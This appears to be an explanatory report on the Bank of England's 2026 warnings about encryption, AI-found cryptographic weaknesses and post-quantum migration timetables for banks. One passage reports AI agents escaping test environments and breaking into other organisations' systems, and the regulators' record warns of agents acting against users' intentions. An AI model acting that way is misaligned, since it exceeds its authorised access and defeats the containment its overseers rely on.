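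The Bank therefore advised firms to map their systems, software and data, and to compile a cryptographic inventory, a record of where they depended on cryptography. It also advised them to begin planning their migration, the replacement of existing public-key cryptography with post-quantum methods, because the work was large and had to fit into investment plans covering several years. Firms should ask important suppliers how they were preparing, as a bank's own migration would not protect it from a supplier that had not migrated. They should also be able to speed up if quantum computers, technical standards, suppliers' products or the "threat environment" changed.

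This page is the earliest Bank statement described here that connects frontier AI with migration. The Bank cited AI's progress as a reason to expect surprises from quantum computing. It did not suggest that AI might advance cryptanalysis by finding a better way to attack RSA, elliptic curves or lattices. Such a discovery could count as a change in the threat environment, but the Bank did not give it as an example.

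The Bank published the report about three weeks before Anthropic announced its attack on HAWK on 28 July, which helps explain the omission. Until then, the most prominent public evidence about AI and cyber security concerned software flaws, and the Bank had followed that evidence closely. Its advice on encryption was still useful for the danger that emerged in November, since a firm needs an inventory and a migration plan whether the threat comes from a quantum computer or a new mathematical result.

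### The warning to the G20

Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies in a letter dated 28 August, a month after the HAWK result. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities. The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarised his most immediate concern about frontier AI as its effect on cyber risk, and its summary did not mention encryption.

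Bailey wrote that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers. This applied the Bank's July argument internationally. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* noted that AI companies had since reported several incidents in which their agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents made it harder to dismiss the earlier results as limited to simulations, but they did not show that AI could break into a well-defended bank.

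Bailey's requests to firms were also a little firmer. In July he had mentioned rebuilding from bare metal as an option the Bank was considering. In August he stressed the importance of being able to restore critical systems and data that way after a serious attack. Seers reported for Reuters that he also asked governments to support the safe release and use of advanced models, and said many countries had no system for managing their deployment. The FSB could not order banks to act on his requests, because it works through national authorities.

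Bailey returned to the subject at the end of September. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reported that Bailey wanted rigorous testing of frontier models. The Bank again warned about cyber threats, and also about $450 billion of AI-related debt.

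## What did Bank of England officials say in November and December 2026?

Bank of England officials spoke about the safety of banks' encryption on four publicly known occasions between 19 November and 2 December 2026. The first was a committee meeting six days before Aaronson's post, and the Bank published an official record of it. The evidence for the other three comes from the press. The most urgent wording comes from the weakest source, a Reuters report based on two unnamed people who had been briefed on a private meeting.

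| Date | Occasion | Danger cited | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, published 26 November | Financial Policy Committee meeting | Quantum computers, with AI as a second possible cause | The Bank's official record |
| Reported 30 November | Industry roundtable | Quantum computers | Trade press report |
| 1 December | Treasury Committee hearing | Recent research in cryptography | Journalist's paraphrase |
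| 2 December | First meeting of the Systemic Resilience Council | Unclear | Reuters, citing two unnamed people |

### The committee meeting of 19 November

The FPC discussed encryption jointly with the two committees through which the Bank supervises banks, insurers and financial market infrastructure. Eleven FPC members attended, including Bailey, Breeden and Katharine Braddick, the chief executive of the PRA. A Treasury official attended without a vote. A week later, on 26 November, the Bank published its half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* and a record of the meeting.

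The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) is the best evidence of the Bank's position in this period, because the Bank wrote it and published it under its own name. It gives the committee's agreed view, so it doesn't show which member raised a point or whether anyone disagreed.

Encryption took up little of the meeting. Three of the record's 65 numbered paragraphs deal with quantum computing, and far more deal with a plan to lower the capital that banks must hold. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press) put the capital plan and the debts behind the AI boom in the headline of its report on the day's news, *英国央行拟下调银行资本要求 并警示AI热潮背后的债务风险* (2026). It added that the Bank had for the first time asked financial firms to prioritise updating the security of their information systems.

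The Bank's July report had already advised firms to compile a cryptographic inventory and start planning their migration, and the Financial Policy Committee noted in November that it had said so before, so "for the first time" is true only in a narrow sense. The committee now called an orderly move to post-quantum cryptography "the immediate financial stability priority", and it wanted the firms most important to the financial system to move faster than the National Cyber Security Centre's timetable.

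The committee's main worry about public-key cryptography was forgery. It said these methods are used to set up keys, prove identity and sign documents, among other things. If they failed, it said, people could lose confidence that financial contracts, transactions and "long-lived authoritative records" were genuine and unaltered.

Suppose two banks digitally signed a 20-year contract in 2020, and in 2033 someone learns to compute the secret signing keys from the public ones. That person could write a version with different terms and give it a valid signature. The banks would then need other evidence to show which version was the original, such as a dated copy held by a third party. A bank with millions of signed records would have to find such evidence for each disputed one.

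The FPC thought the damage could threaten financial stability if it reached the largest firms, market infrastructure or a supplier that many firms share. It also said that weaknesses common to many firms, late migration or migration mistakes would amplify disruption because financial firms are so closely connected. The Bank had applied this reasoning to shared software and suppliers in July, and now applied it to encryption too.

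### The reference to AI

In its discussion of quantum computing, the FPC said that public-key methods might be compromised by the development of quantum computers or by "the use of frontier AI to exploit cryptographic vulnerabilities". This went further than the July report, in which the Bank had treated AI's progress as a sign that quantum computing might also advance faster than expected.

But the phrase could mean either a weakness in the mathematics, like the one in HAWK, or a bug in a product, like Heartbleed, which an AI model could exploit without any mathematical discovery. The committee did not say which it meant and gave no example.

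AI's role in breaking encryption was also easy to miss. The record's opening summary attributes the danger to quantum computing alone and warns about AI separately. The heading above the paragraph that mentions AI's role also attributes the danger only to quantum computing.

The separate, much longer warning concerned AI agents that act against their users' intentions and, as in July, criminals who use open-weight models to find and exploit software flaws. It did not mention cryptography.

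The committee also discussed AI agents that make payments for consumers. It wanted firms to be able to establish which agent had acted, for whom and with what permission. The FPC did not link this to the methods it wanted replaced, but firms would probably use digital signatures as proof and so build new services on those methods.

The Bank wrote in the summary of its record that the danger from quantum computing lies "further ahead", but in the body it wrote that the "principal near-term threat" is to public-key cryptography and called the move to new methods an "immediate" priority. It probably meant that quantum computers would defeat public-key cryptography before other parts of banks' security, and that firms must start replacing it now because the work takes years. The committee did not say that it expected quantum computers to break public-key cryptography soon.

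### The industry roundtable

The next report was *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026), on the financial news site Risk.net. Clancy wrote that the Bank had emphasised the need for speed at an industry roundtable. Risk.net published the article at 4.30am on Monday 30 November. Anthropic released its lattice papers later that day, so the Bank could not have been responding to their publication.

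It is less certain whether the roundtable came before Aaronson's post. The article about the roundtable was published before dawn on a Monday, so the event probably took place the previous week or earlier. Aaronson posted on the Wednesday of that previous week, so the roundtable could have come before or after the rumour began.

Risk.net's headline and summary are about quantum security and do not mention AI. "Act now" may also be a weaker warning than it appears, because the FPC had said that firms should begin planning now, and the headline could fairly describe an official repeating that at the roundtable. The article is better evidence than an anonymous rumour because Clancy is a named reporter at a specialist publication, but a headline doesn't reliably show how strongly an official spoke.

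### Braddick's evidence to Parliament

Braddick gave evidence to the Treasury Committee on Tuesday 1 December, the day after Anthropic released its papers. She said that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research and what it meant for financial institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). This is the only one of the four occasions on which a named Bank official reportedly expressed concern about new cryptographic research.

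Business Quarter, a British business news site, paraphrased Braddick and did not quote her. It wrote that her comments "followed the publication" of Anthropic's four papers, which suggests that she had the papers in mind but does not show that she named Anthropic or attributed her concern to AI. The site's description of her comments would also fit the HAWK result or the rumours that had been circulating for almost a week.

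The article also reports, again without quoting anyone, that regulators urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weaknesses in cryptography. A contingency plan, unlike a migration plan, covers the possibility that the old method fails before the bank has replaced it. It might list the services the bank would suspend and describe how staff would confirm a large payment if they could no longer trust the signature on it. If the report is accurate, the regulators were preparing for a case not covered by the NCSC's timetable, which is based on the assumption that the old methods will last until organisations have replaced them.

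The NCSC was more reassuring that day, judging the lattice research a theoretical advance and not a practical threat. It kept its timetable. Whitehouse stressed that organisations should include the necessary investment in their business plans.

Braddick's concern is compatible with the NCSC's reassurance. The NCSC was assessing whether anyone could use the new attack. As a bank supervisor, Braddick also had to consider whether firms could cope if a later discovery were worse, and the papers gave her a reason to raise that question.

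### Why the Bank created the Systemic Resilience Council

Braddick also told the Treasury Committee that the Systemic Resilience Council would meet for the first time the next day. The Bank of England had announced the council in the record published on 26 November, which said the Bank intended to set it up so that its representatives and senior industry figures could coordinate action. The council would build on the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, through which public authorities and financial firms already worked together.

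The FPC argued that more coordination was needed because the system can be weak even if every firm in it is well prepared. A bank that recovers quickly from an attack still depends on shared suppliers, and it cannot solve that problem alone. The Bank and the industry were therefore working out which activities would have to continue, or restart first, after a severe disruption. They began with retail and wholesale payments and the sterling interest-rate markets, including settlement of British government bond trades.

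Firms were also adopting AI, preparing to record assets as digital tokens and replacing their encryption, all at the same time. These large projects all needed skilled staff and managers' attention. The committee hoped that coordination would help with problems common to many firms, and that the whole sector might share some cyber security tools.

Post-quantum migration was therefore one of several reasons for the council. The Bank had planned the council by 19 November, before Aaronson's post and the American agencies' announcement of 2 December, so it was not an emergency response to either. Both events may have changed what its members discussed.

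### What Reuters reported about the first meeting

The council met on Wednesday 2 December. According to Business Quarter, the meeting was to bring together regulators and senior representatives of financial institutions and infrastructure providers. Neither Business Quarter nor the Bank's record names the people or firms involved, so it is unclear which banks heard the Bank's message directly.

The account of what the Bank said there comes from a Reuters report of Friday 4 December. Reuters relied on two people briefed on the discussions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). They may not have attended the discussions themselves, and may have passed on someone else's summary.

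Other outlets retold the same report in different words, so their articles do not confirm one another. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) said the Bank told lenders to move to post-quantum cryptography "as soon as possible". The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) said the Bank was pressing lenders to adopt it "immediately", but had told them at the meeting that they needed to "move faster".

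The difference in wording matters to a bank. A firm that had planned to finish in 2035 could move faster by finishing in 2032, while immediate adoption would mean changing systems before the firm had found everywhere it uses the old methods. The milder wording is more likely, because the FPC had asked for an "orderly" transition less than two weeks earlier.

The News International also wrote that the Bank was speeding up earlier timelines that had given banks years to adapt. But Business Quarter reported the next day that nobody had publicly set a replacement timetable or a revised legal deadline. The Bank may have pressed firms to finish before the existing dates without changing them, as the FPC had already done for the most important firms.

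It is also unclear from the secondhand reports whether the Bank mentioned AI at the meeting or gave it as its reason for urgency. The News International reported that AI companies' advances had brought the danger closer, but it attributed this to warnings from authorities and technology companies in general. The American agencies had issued one such warning on the day the council met.

The central claim is still credible because Reuters is an established news agency and the message is consistent with what the Bank itself had published. The Reuters report adds evidence that the Bank took this message directly to senior industry figures.

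### Did the Bank know about the secret discoveries?

None of the Bank's public statements shows that it knew about the secret discoveries, and no Bank official is reported to have disclosed a briefing from an AI company. It is still natural to suspect that the Bank knew, because its warnings came close to the rumour and OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed that the discoveries were real.

The suspicion has some basis. The companies said they had made their discoveries in "recent months", which could mean before 19 November. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels, but the reports of his remarks do not say when. The Bank has regular contact with the NCSC, which takes part in the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum. The Bank launched the forum in July so that large financial firms could compare their experience of frontier AI. A warning could have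 reached the Bank through such contacts, although the forum, whose stated purpose is to share lessons, would be an unlikely place to disclose a secret.

The public evidence is enough to explain what the Bank said. By 19 November, the Bank had been preparing for quantum computers for more than a year, and Anthropic had published the attack on HAWK four months earlier. An official who knew only these facts could have written the FPC's sentence about AI. Braddick spoke after Anthropic released its papers, so she too had a public reason for concern. The council met on the day of the American agencies' announcement, which anyone there could have read about.

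The attendance list for 19 November includes nobody from the NCSC or an AI company. This is weak evidence that the FPC was unaware of the discoveries, because members could have heard about them elsewhere. The unchanged timetable is also weak evidence, because an official who knew might leave the dates alone to avoid revealing the secret. On 1 December the NCSC discussed the lattice papers and kept its timetable. Two days later Whitehouse confirmed a separate discovery that affected other algorithms. The NCSC may already have known about that discovery on 1 December.

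No Bank official is reported to have said that encryption could fail within months. The dates in the FPC's record come from the NCSC's roadmap, and the earliest is the end of 2028, for completing a migration plan. Other outlets' versions of Reuters' account of the council meeting convey urgency but include no forecast of when encryption might be broken.

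## How soon do security agencies and researchers think bank encryption could fail?

The agencies and companies known to have information about the secret discoveries have not publicly said when bank encryption might fail. They say there is no immediate threat, but they want organisations to replace their encryption faster. The claim that outsiders could read banking and state secrets within months goes well beyond what they have said.

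### Where the talk of "months" came from

That claim was circulating by the last weekend of November, and it is hard to trace to anyone with evidence. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, rumours had been building for about two weeks by 1 December, including false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA. The rumours therefore began around 16 November, when Anthropic sent its lattice results to outside cryptographers, and news of those results probably fed them. Before the papers came out, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA.

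Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that, as of 29 November, there was still no public evidence of a practical break. The next day the *New York Post* ran a story that AI could "soon" break the encryption protecting much of the internet. Aaronson was the best-known named source for the rumour, and a reader told him on his blog that the newspaper had somewhat misquoted him. His own post on 30 November did not estimate when anyone could attack a bank.

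"Within months" could also refer to either the publication of a result or the first usable attack. Anthropic published its lattice papers five days after Aaronson's first post, but the attack they describe needs a quantum computer that nobody has. Someone who heard that a major result was coming soon could easily have repeated this as a warning that encryption would soon fail. That would fit the order of events, but nobody has shown that the claim began this way.

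Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, only months away, with critical systems done sooner. They announced this on 5 December, so it can't be the source of a claim made in November. The date is a target for their defences, and they did not say they expected an attack by then.

### The British assessment

Business Quarter reported that the NCSC's 1 December assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers found a theoretical advance on one of the problems behind the standardised post-quantum algorithms, but no practical threat to the algorithms themselves, because an attacker would need too much computing power. The agency advised organisations to keep to the existing timetable, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

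CIRG, the panel of cryptographers, had reached the same view of the standards a day before the NCSC. Its members work mostly at universities, and CIRG lists them as serving in a personal capacity, so the NCSC's conclusion had support from outside government.

Both assessments covered only the encryption that banks are moving to, so the NCSC's first assessment was not a general all-clear. On 3 December, Whitehouse confirmed the separate discovery about algorithms already in use and said it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers.

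Martin reported that Whitehouse nevertheless told journalists he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security", and that people generally "should not worry about their bank account security". He therefore saw different risks for banking secrets and state secrets, which the rumour had combined. An intelligence agency can spend heavily on one message and wait years to read it, while a thief usually needs an attack that is cheap and works now. But Whitehouse did not explain his judgement, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing what the discovery is.

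He was less relaxed about replacing encryption. Some organisations had treated the NCSC's deadlines as optional, he said, and "these aren't optional". He also rejected the excuse that a quantum computer able to break encryption might never arrive. In early December the NCSC warned in a blog post, *Cryptographic agility* (2026), that cryptography was developing "more quickly than we are used to".

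### Two American statements on one day

The NSA issued two documents on 2 December. In the first, it told the owners, operators and suppliers of the US government's most sensitive classified and military networks, known as national security systems, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (NSA, 2026). The agency described AI companies' discoveries, together with older concerns about quantum computers, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Sexton, 2026, *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data*).

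The second document was a joint statement for a wider audience from the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The official copy on the NSA website is dated 2 December. The three bodies wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned, but they wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly because AI was developing so fast.

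The NSA put its name to both documents on the same day, and they don't contradict each other. A threat can be "significant", which describes how much harm it could do, without being "immediate and widespread", which describes how soon it could happen and how many systems it could reach. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026), on the website ITPro, understandably presented this as a disagreement. According to the article's summary, the American government saw no immediate threat "but its own NSA disagrees".

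The advice to accelerate immediately can also make sense if the danger is distant. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test that adds the number of years data must stay secret to the number of years needed to replace the encryption. If the total is greater than the number of years until someone can break the old encryption, an attacker who records the data can read some of it while it is still sensitive.

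Suppose replacing the encryption takes 5 years and a break is 15 years away. If a classified file must stay secret for 25 years, its owner is already late, although nobody can break the encryption today, because 25 + 5 = 30, which is more than 15. A payment instruction that is sensitive for only one year passes the test, because 1 + 5 = 6. A bank holds both kinds of data. For its signatures, except those on old contracts, the bank only needs to finish the replacement before the break.

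The test explains why the NSA gave its strongest advice to the people who guard state secrets. Matishak and Martin reported that the agency also warned that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later, and that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could mean costly replacements. Some of the urgency predated the discoveries, since Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the advice came shortly before a 1 January deadline in CNSA 2.0, the NSA's set of approved algorithms for these systems.

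The technical guidance published with the advice listed several encryption methods for operators to find and remove, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. This is weaker evidence of a break than it may appear, because the government had not approved these methods for national security systems and the NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

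### What the denials leave open

The two American documents can both be true, but they do not settle how serious the discoveries are. The NSA discussed AI and quantum computers together, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes to the "significant threat". The joint denial covers only an "immediate and widespread" threat, so it could still be true if a few systems were at risk this week or every bank were at risk in ten years.

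Later statements were firmer. The office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, commented on 3 December, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

| Date | Source of the statement | Wording on timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | Three American agencies, on the NSA website | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | Burnham's office, paraphrased by The News International | A serious risk, but neither imminent nor pervasive |
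| 3 December | Whitehouse of the NCSC, quoted by Martin | "there is no immediate threat" |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

Burnham's office went furthest, denying both that the danger was near and that it was broad. But this is a newspaper's paraphrase, and the exact wording could matter. Whitehouse most plainly denied an immediate threat, but nobody said whether "immediate" covered the next few weeks or the next few years.

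These four statements are not independent checks. The American agencies wrote that they made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". The companies later said they had also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. If the companies had misjudged the danger, the governments might have repeated the mistake.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, thought the companies' statement strongly suggested that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent. This is reasonable, since both companies would suffer badly if they denied a danger and it appeared weeks later, but the statement is weaker evidence about the risk to banks in 2029.

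### The technology companies' support

Several large technology companies backed the American advice on the day it appeared. In a two-sentence statement, as reproduced in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, they supported moving to the NIST post-quantum standards "as soon as possible" and said they were helping organisations and governments do so. They did not mention AI, describe a weakness or estimate when encryption might fail.

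Reports differ on how many companies signed. Eddy (2026), in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, counted nine, which Sexton named as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, listed eight, leaving out Meta. The privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that eight had endorsed the guidance that day. Meta may have joined later.

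The signatures show that companies which run much of the internet's infrastructure want a faster move to the new standards and still trust them. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the secret because they had made the discoveries, but the signatures do not show that the other seven companies did. Some of those seven sell cloud and security services that customers may need for the change, so they have a commercial interest in it as well as useful experience.

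The announcements alarmed people partly because they were unusual. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told *Newsweek* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and had surprised him. Cloudflare's chief executive also posted on X, in a tone that Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, called "slightly unhelpful". Postlethwaite noted that the executive had since moderated it.

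### Three possible discoveries

On 3 December, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, Postlethwaite gave three possible reasons for the warnings. Researchers might have found a new way to attack one of the problems behind current encryption, such as RSA. They might have found a better method for a quantum computer, so that a smaller or less reliable machine would be enough. Or they might have improved quantum error correction, which keeps a quantum computer's calculations accurate, and this could also allow a smaller machine. He said nothing public made any of these more or less plausible.

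The companies' statement two days later made error correction an unlikely explanation. They described weaknesses that had always existed "in the underlying mathematics" of the encryption, whereas better error correction would improve the machine attacking it.

The other two possibilities lead to very different dates. If the discovery only helps quantum computers, banks can judge how long they have by tracking progress in the hardware. If it is an efficient attack that runs on ordinary computers, which Postlethwaite said would be "fairly serious", the equipment already exists, and the remaining time depends on who knows the method. If an attack on ordinary computers still needs too much computing power to run, further research might reduce the amount needed without warning.

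Vladi Sassone, who studies cyber security at the University of Southampton, did not claim to have seen the secret work. He thought AI had found theoretical weaknesses that could not yet be exploited in practice because of cost and other technical obstacles. He still called it a "watershed moment" because AI was improving daily and the attacks it found would get faster and more sophisticated.

### The case for expecting less time

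The best argument for alarm is that other people may find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that any laboratory with a good enough model could have done the same. The companies warned that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". In July the Bank of England estimated that openly available models were perhaps four to eight months behind the frontier. If a similar lag applies here, models that anyone can download might be able to repeat the search during 2027.

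The lag may be longer here because the companies were testing models they had not released. If the weakness is only theoretical, anyone who repeated the discovery would also still have to turn it into a working attack. These are good reasons to doubt that criminals will be reading bank traffic within months. They are less reassuring about a state that can afford specialists and very large computers, and Whitehouse placed the threat at that level.

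A second argument is that AI is speeding up mathematics. People took twelve years to make the attacks on SHA-1 practical, but Aaronson wrote that decades of mathematical research now "happen in weeks". If AI shortens each step between a theoretical weakness and a usable attack, past cases are a poor guide to how long banks have.

Even with faster mathematics, engineers must still build a quantum computer, and experts cited by Matishak and Martin thought that quantum computers were years from use outside research laboratories. AI could speed up that engineering too, but the published evidence of AI's speed is mostly about proofs and software. An attack that runs on ordinary computers would not require this engineering, so the disagreement over timing depends largely on whether an attack needs a quantum computer, which the companies and agencies have kept secret.

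Slow migration makes any mistake more serious. The British timetable runs to 2035, while the two companies that know most about the weaknesses want to finish within about seven months. Some of this gap exists because a young technology company controls much of its own software, whereas a bank has to change old systems in step with suppliers and other banks. But a bank that needs eight years to migrate would still be exposed if its encryption failed in five, so it cannot wait for proof that the failure will come that early.

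Whitehouse offered some reassurance, saying that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Customers who use reputable services and automatic updates will get this protection without doing anything. But the figure measures encrypted traffic, so it is little evidence about the signatures on payments and contracts, which were the FPC's main worry. It also does not show how far banks have progressed inside their own networks.

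### The case for calm

Nobody has published a practical break of the encryption that banks use, but this became much less reassuring in December, when two companies said they had found weaknesses and would not publish their methods.

The lack of visible damage is better evidence that criminals cannot yet forge a bank's signatures. A criminal who could would probably steal money, and the bank would eventually notice that its accounts did not match. No official has reported such a theft. Secret decryption would leave no similar trace, so the lack of reported thefts is little evidence that an intelligence agency is not reading stored messages.

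The response of officials who know about the discovery is also a reason for calm. The NCSC kept its timetable even after Whitehouse had publicly confirmed the discovery. It may have judged that the dates were still safe enough, or that organisations could not realistically move faster.

Soghoian argues that people should not have to rely on such guesses. In his view, the experts who could explain the danger are staying quiet, and the resulting panic is "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades". He wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them speak, and communicate with the public through NIST rather than the NSA. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it may benefit from keeping a weakness secret. NIST issued a statement on 3 December, but Soghoian criticised it for what it left out.

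Soghoian's proposal partly addresses the companies' objection that publishing would help attackers, because experts could describe the type of computer needed, or the size of key at risk, without describing a method. Even those details might help a rival laboratory decide where to look, but they would let a bank judge whether to replace its oldest RSA keys this winter or keep to a multi-year plan.

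Soghoian also thinks that stopping AI companies' research into cryptography would be unwise and would not work. A pause at American companies might delay the next discovery there and reduce the number of people who could leak it, but it would also leave defenders knowing less about how long the remaining encryption methods can stay secure.

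## What did the Bank of England ask financial institutions to do, and by when?

The Bank of England asked firms to find out where they use cryptography, plan its replacement, prepare for a sudden weakness, and work with their suppliers and each other. By 6 December 2026 it had not announced a new rule on any of this or set a deadline of its own. Firms work to the NCSC's timetable, which runs to 2035, but the FPC wants the firms that matter most to the financial system to move faster.

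### The requests and their legal force

The Bank made some of its requests in published reports and others in conversation, and they do not all carry the same weight.

| Request | Where the Bank made it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Compile a cryptographic inventory | July *Financial Stability Report* | Published advice |
| Plan migration and be able to speed it up | July *Financial Stability Report* | Published advice |
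| Ask suppliers about their plans and coordinate with other firms | July report and the FPC's November record | Published advice |
| Move faster than the NCSC's timetable, if systemically important | The FPC's November record | Published expectation of a committee that cannot give firms orders |
| Make contingency plans for weak cryptography | Regulators' comments around the 1 December hearing, according to Business Quarter | Remark, though existing rules may require something similar |
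| Move faster | Systemic Resilience Council, 2 December, according to Reuters | Remark in a private meeting |

None of these requests came in a PRA rule or supervisory statement.

In the July report, the Bank also told firms to act on May's joint statement, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). That statement was not meant to introduce new expectations, so the Bank was pressing firms to meet general cyber security duties it thought they already had.

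According to Business Quarter, the inventory has to cover the bank's own technology, the applications it buys and its connections with other financial institutions. Often only the supplier knows which encryption method a product uses, so the bank has to ask its suppliers before it can finish the inventory.

The request for contingency plans is the vaguest. Business Quarter gave no date for it and did not describe what a plan should contain.

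The request at the council meeting has no legal force, but it may still have an effect because chief executives heard it, and they can approve budgets that heads of security can only ask for. One chief executive who attended told Reuters that the heads of other big banks and infrastructure firms were there too, according to Sexton. Reuters also said the work was likely to reach retail and wholesale lenders and important outside providers, including cloud companies. The Bank referred Reuters to a statement that it was working with industry to keep the sector "resilient and responsive to rapidly advancing technology".

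### The NCSC's timetable

The NCSC published *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* in March 2025, well before the AI companies announced their discoveries. It offered the dates as "indicative timelines" for industry, government and regulators, and wrote mainly for large organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and companies with custom-built systems. The timetable has three milestones.

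| Date | What an organisation should have done |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Set its goals, found what needs replacing, written a first plan and told suppliers what it needs |
| 2031 | Made the most urgent changes, prepared its infrastructure for the rest and refined the plan |
| 2035 | Completed migration of all its systems, services and products |

The NCSC allowed that a few rarely used technologies might struggle to meet the last date.

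The agency based these dates on how long the work takes, not on a forecast of when someone would build a quantum computer able to break RSA. It expected a large organisation to need two to three years for investigation and planning, and another two to three for the early changes. It thought ten years would be enough for standards and products to mature and for most organisations to adopt them.

This may be one reason the NCSC kept the dates after it learned of the secret discovery. A new weakness can increase the danger to a bank, but it does not help the bank's engineers work faster. The 2035 date is therefore no evidence that the old encryption will last until then.

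### Does the first date mean the start or the end of 2028?

News reports differ by a year on the first date. Business Quarter and the FPC's November record both gave it as the end of 2028, while the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) wrote that the NCSC advised firms to draw up plans by the end of 2027. The NCSC's guidance gives only "By 2028", with no day or month.

The planning phase is better read as ending at the start of 2028, because the NCSC labelled it "To 2028" and the next phase "From 2028 to 2031" when it announced the timetable. The NCSC estimated that planning would take two to three years. Counted from March 2025, that period ends between March 2027 and March 2028.

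The best evidence is a more recent statement by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. On 2 December 2026 he told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to aim to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. Martin also gives the end of 2030 for that work. If "by 2031" means by the first day of 2031, then "by 2028" should mean by the first day of 2028. Business Quarter put the second milestone at the end of 2031, but the same article mentions the NCSC's target of January 2031, so its reading of the first date is less reliable.

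A bank that had not started by 6 December 2026 had almost 13 months until the start of 2028 and almost 25 until the end of that year. A bank could cite the FPC's record to defend the later date, but the extra year is of little use to a systemically important bank, because the FPC asks such banks in the same record to move faster than the timetable.

No deadline had changed by 6 December, but the NCSC changed its tone on 2 December, calling for "urgent action" in line with the existing dates. In his statement, Horne also asked for "a measured approach", KBY Technologies reported.

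### Why the FPC wants the largest firms to go first

The FPC did not name an earlier date for systemically important firms. A large bank that finished in 2034 could claim to have done what the committee asked, though its supervisors might disagree.

The committee's reason was that a failure at a large firm or shared supplier could harm everyone else. There is also a practical reason for large firms to lead, because according to the NCSC, two organisations can start using post-quantum certificates with each other once both have upgraded. If a small bank is ready in 2029 but the large bank through which it makes payments is not ready until 2034, the small bank has to keep accepting its partner's old signatures for five years, and during that time it is exposed to anyone who learns to forge them.

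The FPC's request was also close to what the NCSC already expected. In 2025 the agency wrote that many financial firms operate in global markets, where companies need compatible technology. It expected sectors like finance to focus on migration earlier than others and to stay aligned with their partners abroad.

But the NCSC made the pace depend on the supply of well-made products, and it expected products that use certificates to arrive more slowly than those that keep data confidential. This is a difficulty for the FPC, whose main worry was forged signatures, because certificates help a bank check who signed a payment. A large bank can therefore make early progress on key exchange, but its progress on signatures depends more on standards bodies, suppliers and counterparties.

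In its 2025 guidance, the NCSC expected final post-quantum standards for TLS around 2027 and some standards for other uses by 2028. It also said there was no agreed way to put post-quantum signatures into public web certificates while keeping them compatible with older software. British banks buy many of the same products as American ones, and American policy gives suppliers another reason to be ready. According to Sexton, NIST said in October that it would deprecate the older public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

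### Existing rules that could enforce the requests

The NCSC cannot fine banks for missing its dates, but the PRA and the FCA already have rules that cover much of the problem.

The rules on operational resilience, which took effect in March 2022, are the most useful. A bank must identify its important business services, such as making payments. For each one, it must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable. The bank must document the people, technology and suppliers behind the service, and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios. The Bank of England has similar requirements for financial market infrastructure.

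Suppose a bank's tolerance for disruption to payments is two days, and on a Monday it learns that criminals can forge the signatures it relies on. It has to stop acting on signed instructions or confirm them in another way. If a new signature method will take six months to install and the bank has no fallback, it will exceed its tolerance by Wednesday. The PRA could require the bank to fix this weakness before any such forgery is possible, without needing a rule that mentions post-quantum cryptography.

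Much depends on whether supervisors think encryption could plausibly be broken suddenly. In 2025 a bank could reasonably have argued that it would have years of warning, because people would see quantum computers improving. That argument is harder to make now that the British and American governments have confirmed new weaknesses in algorithms already in use.

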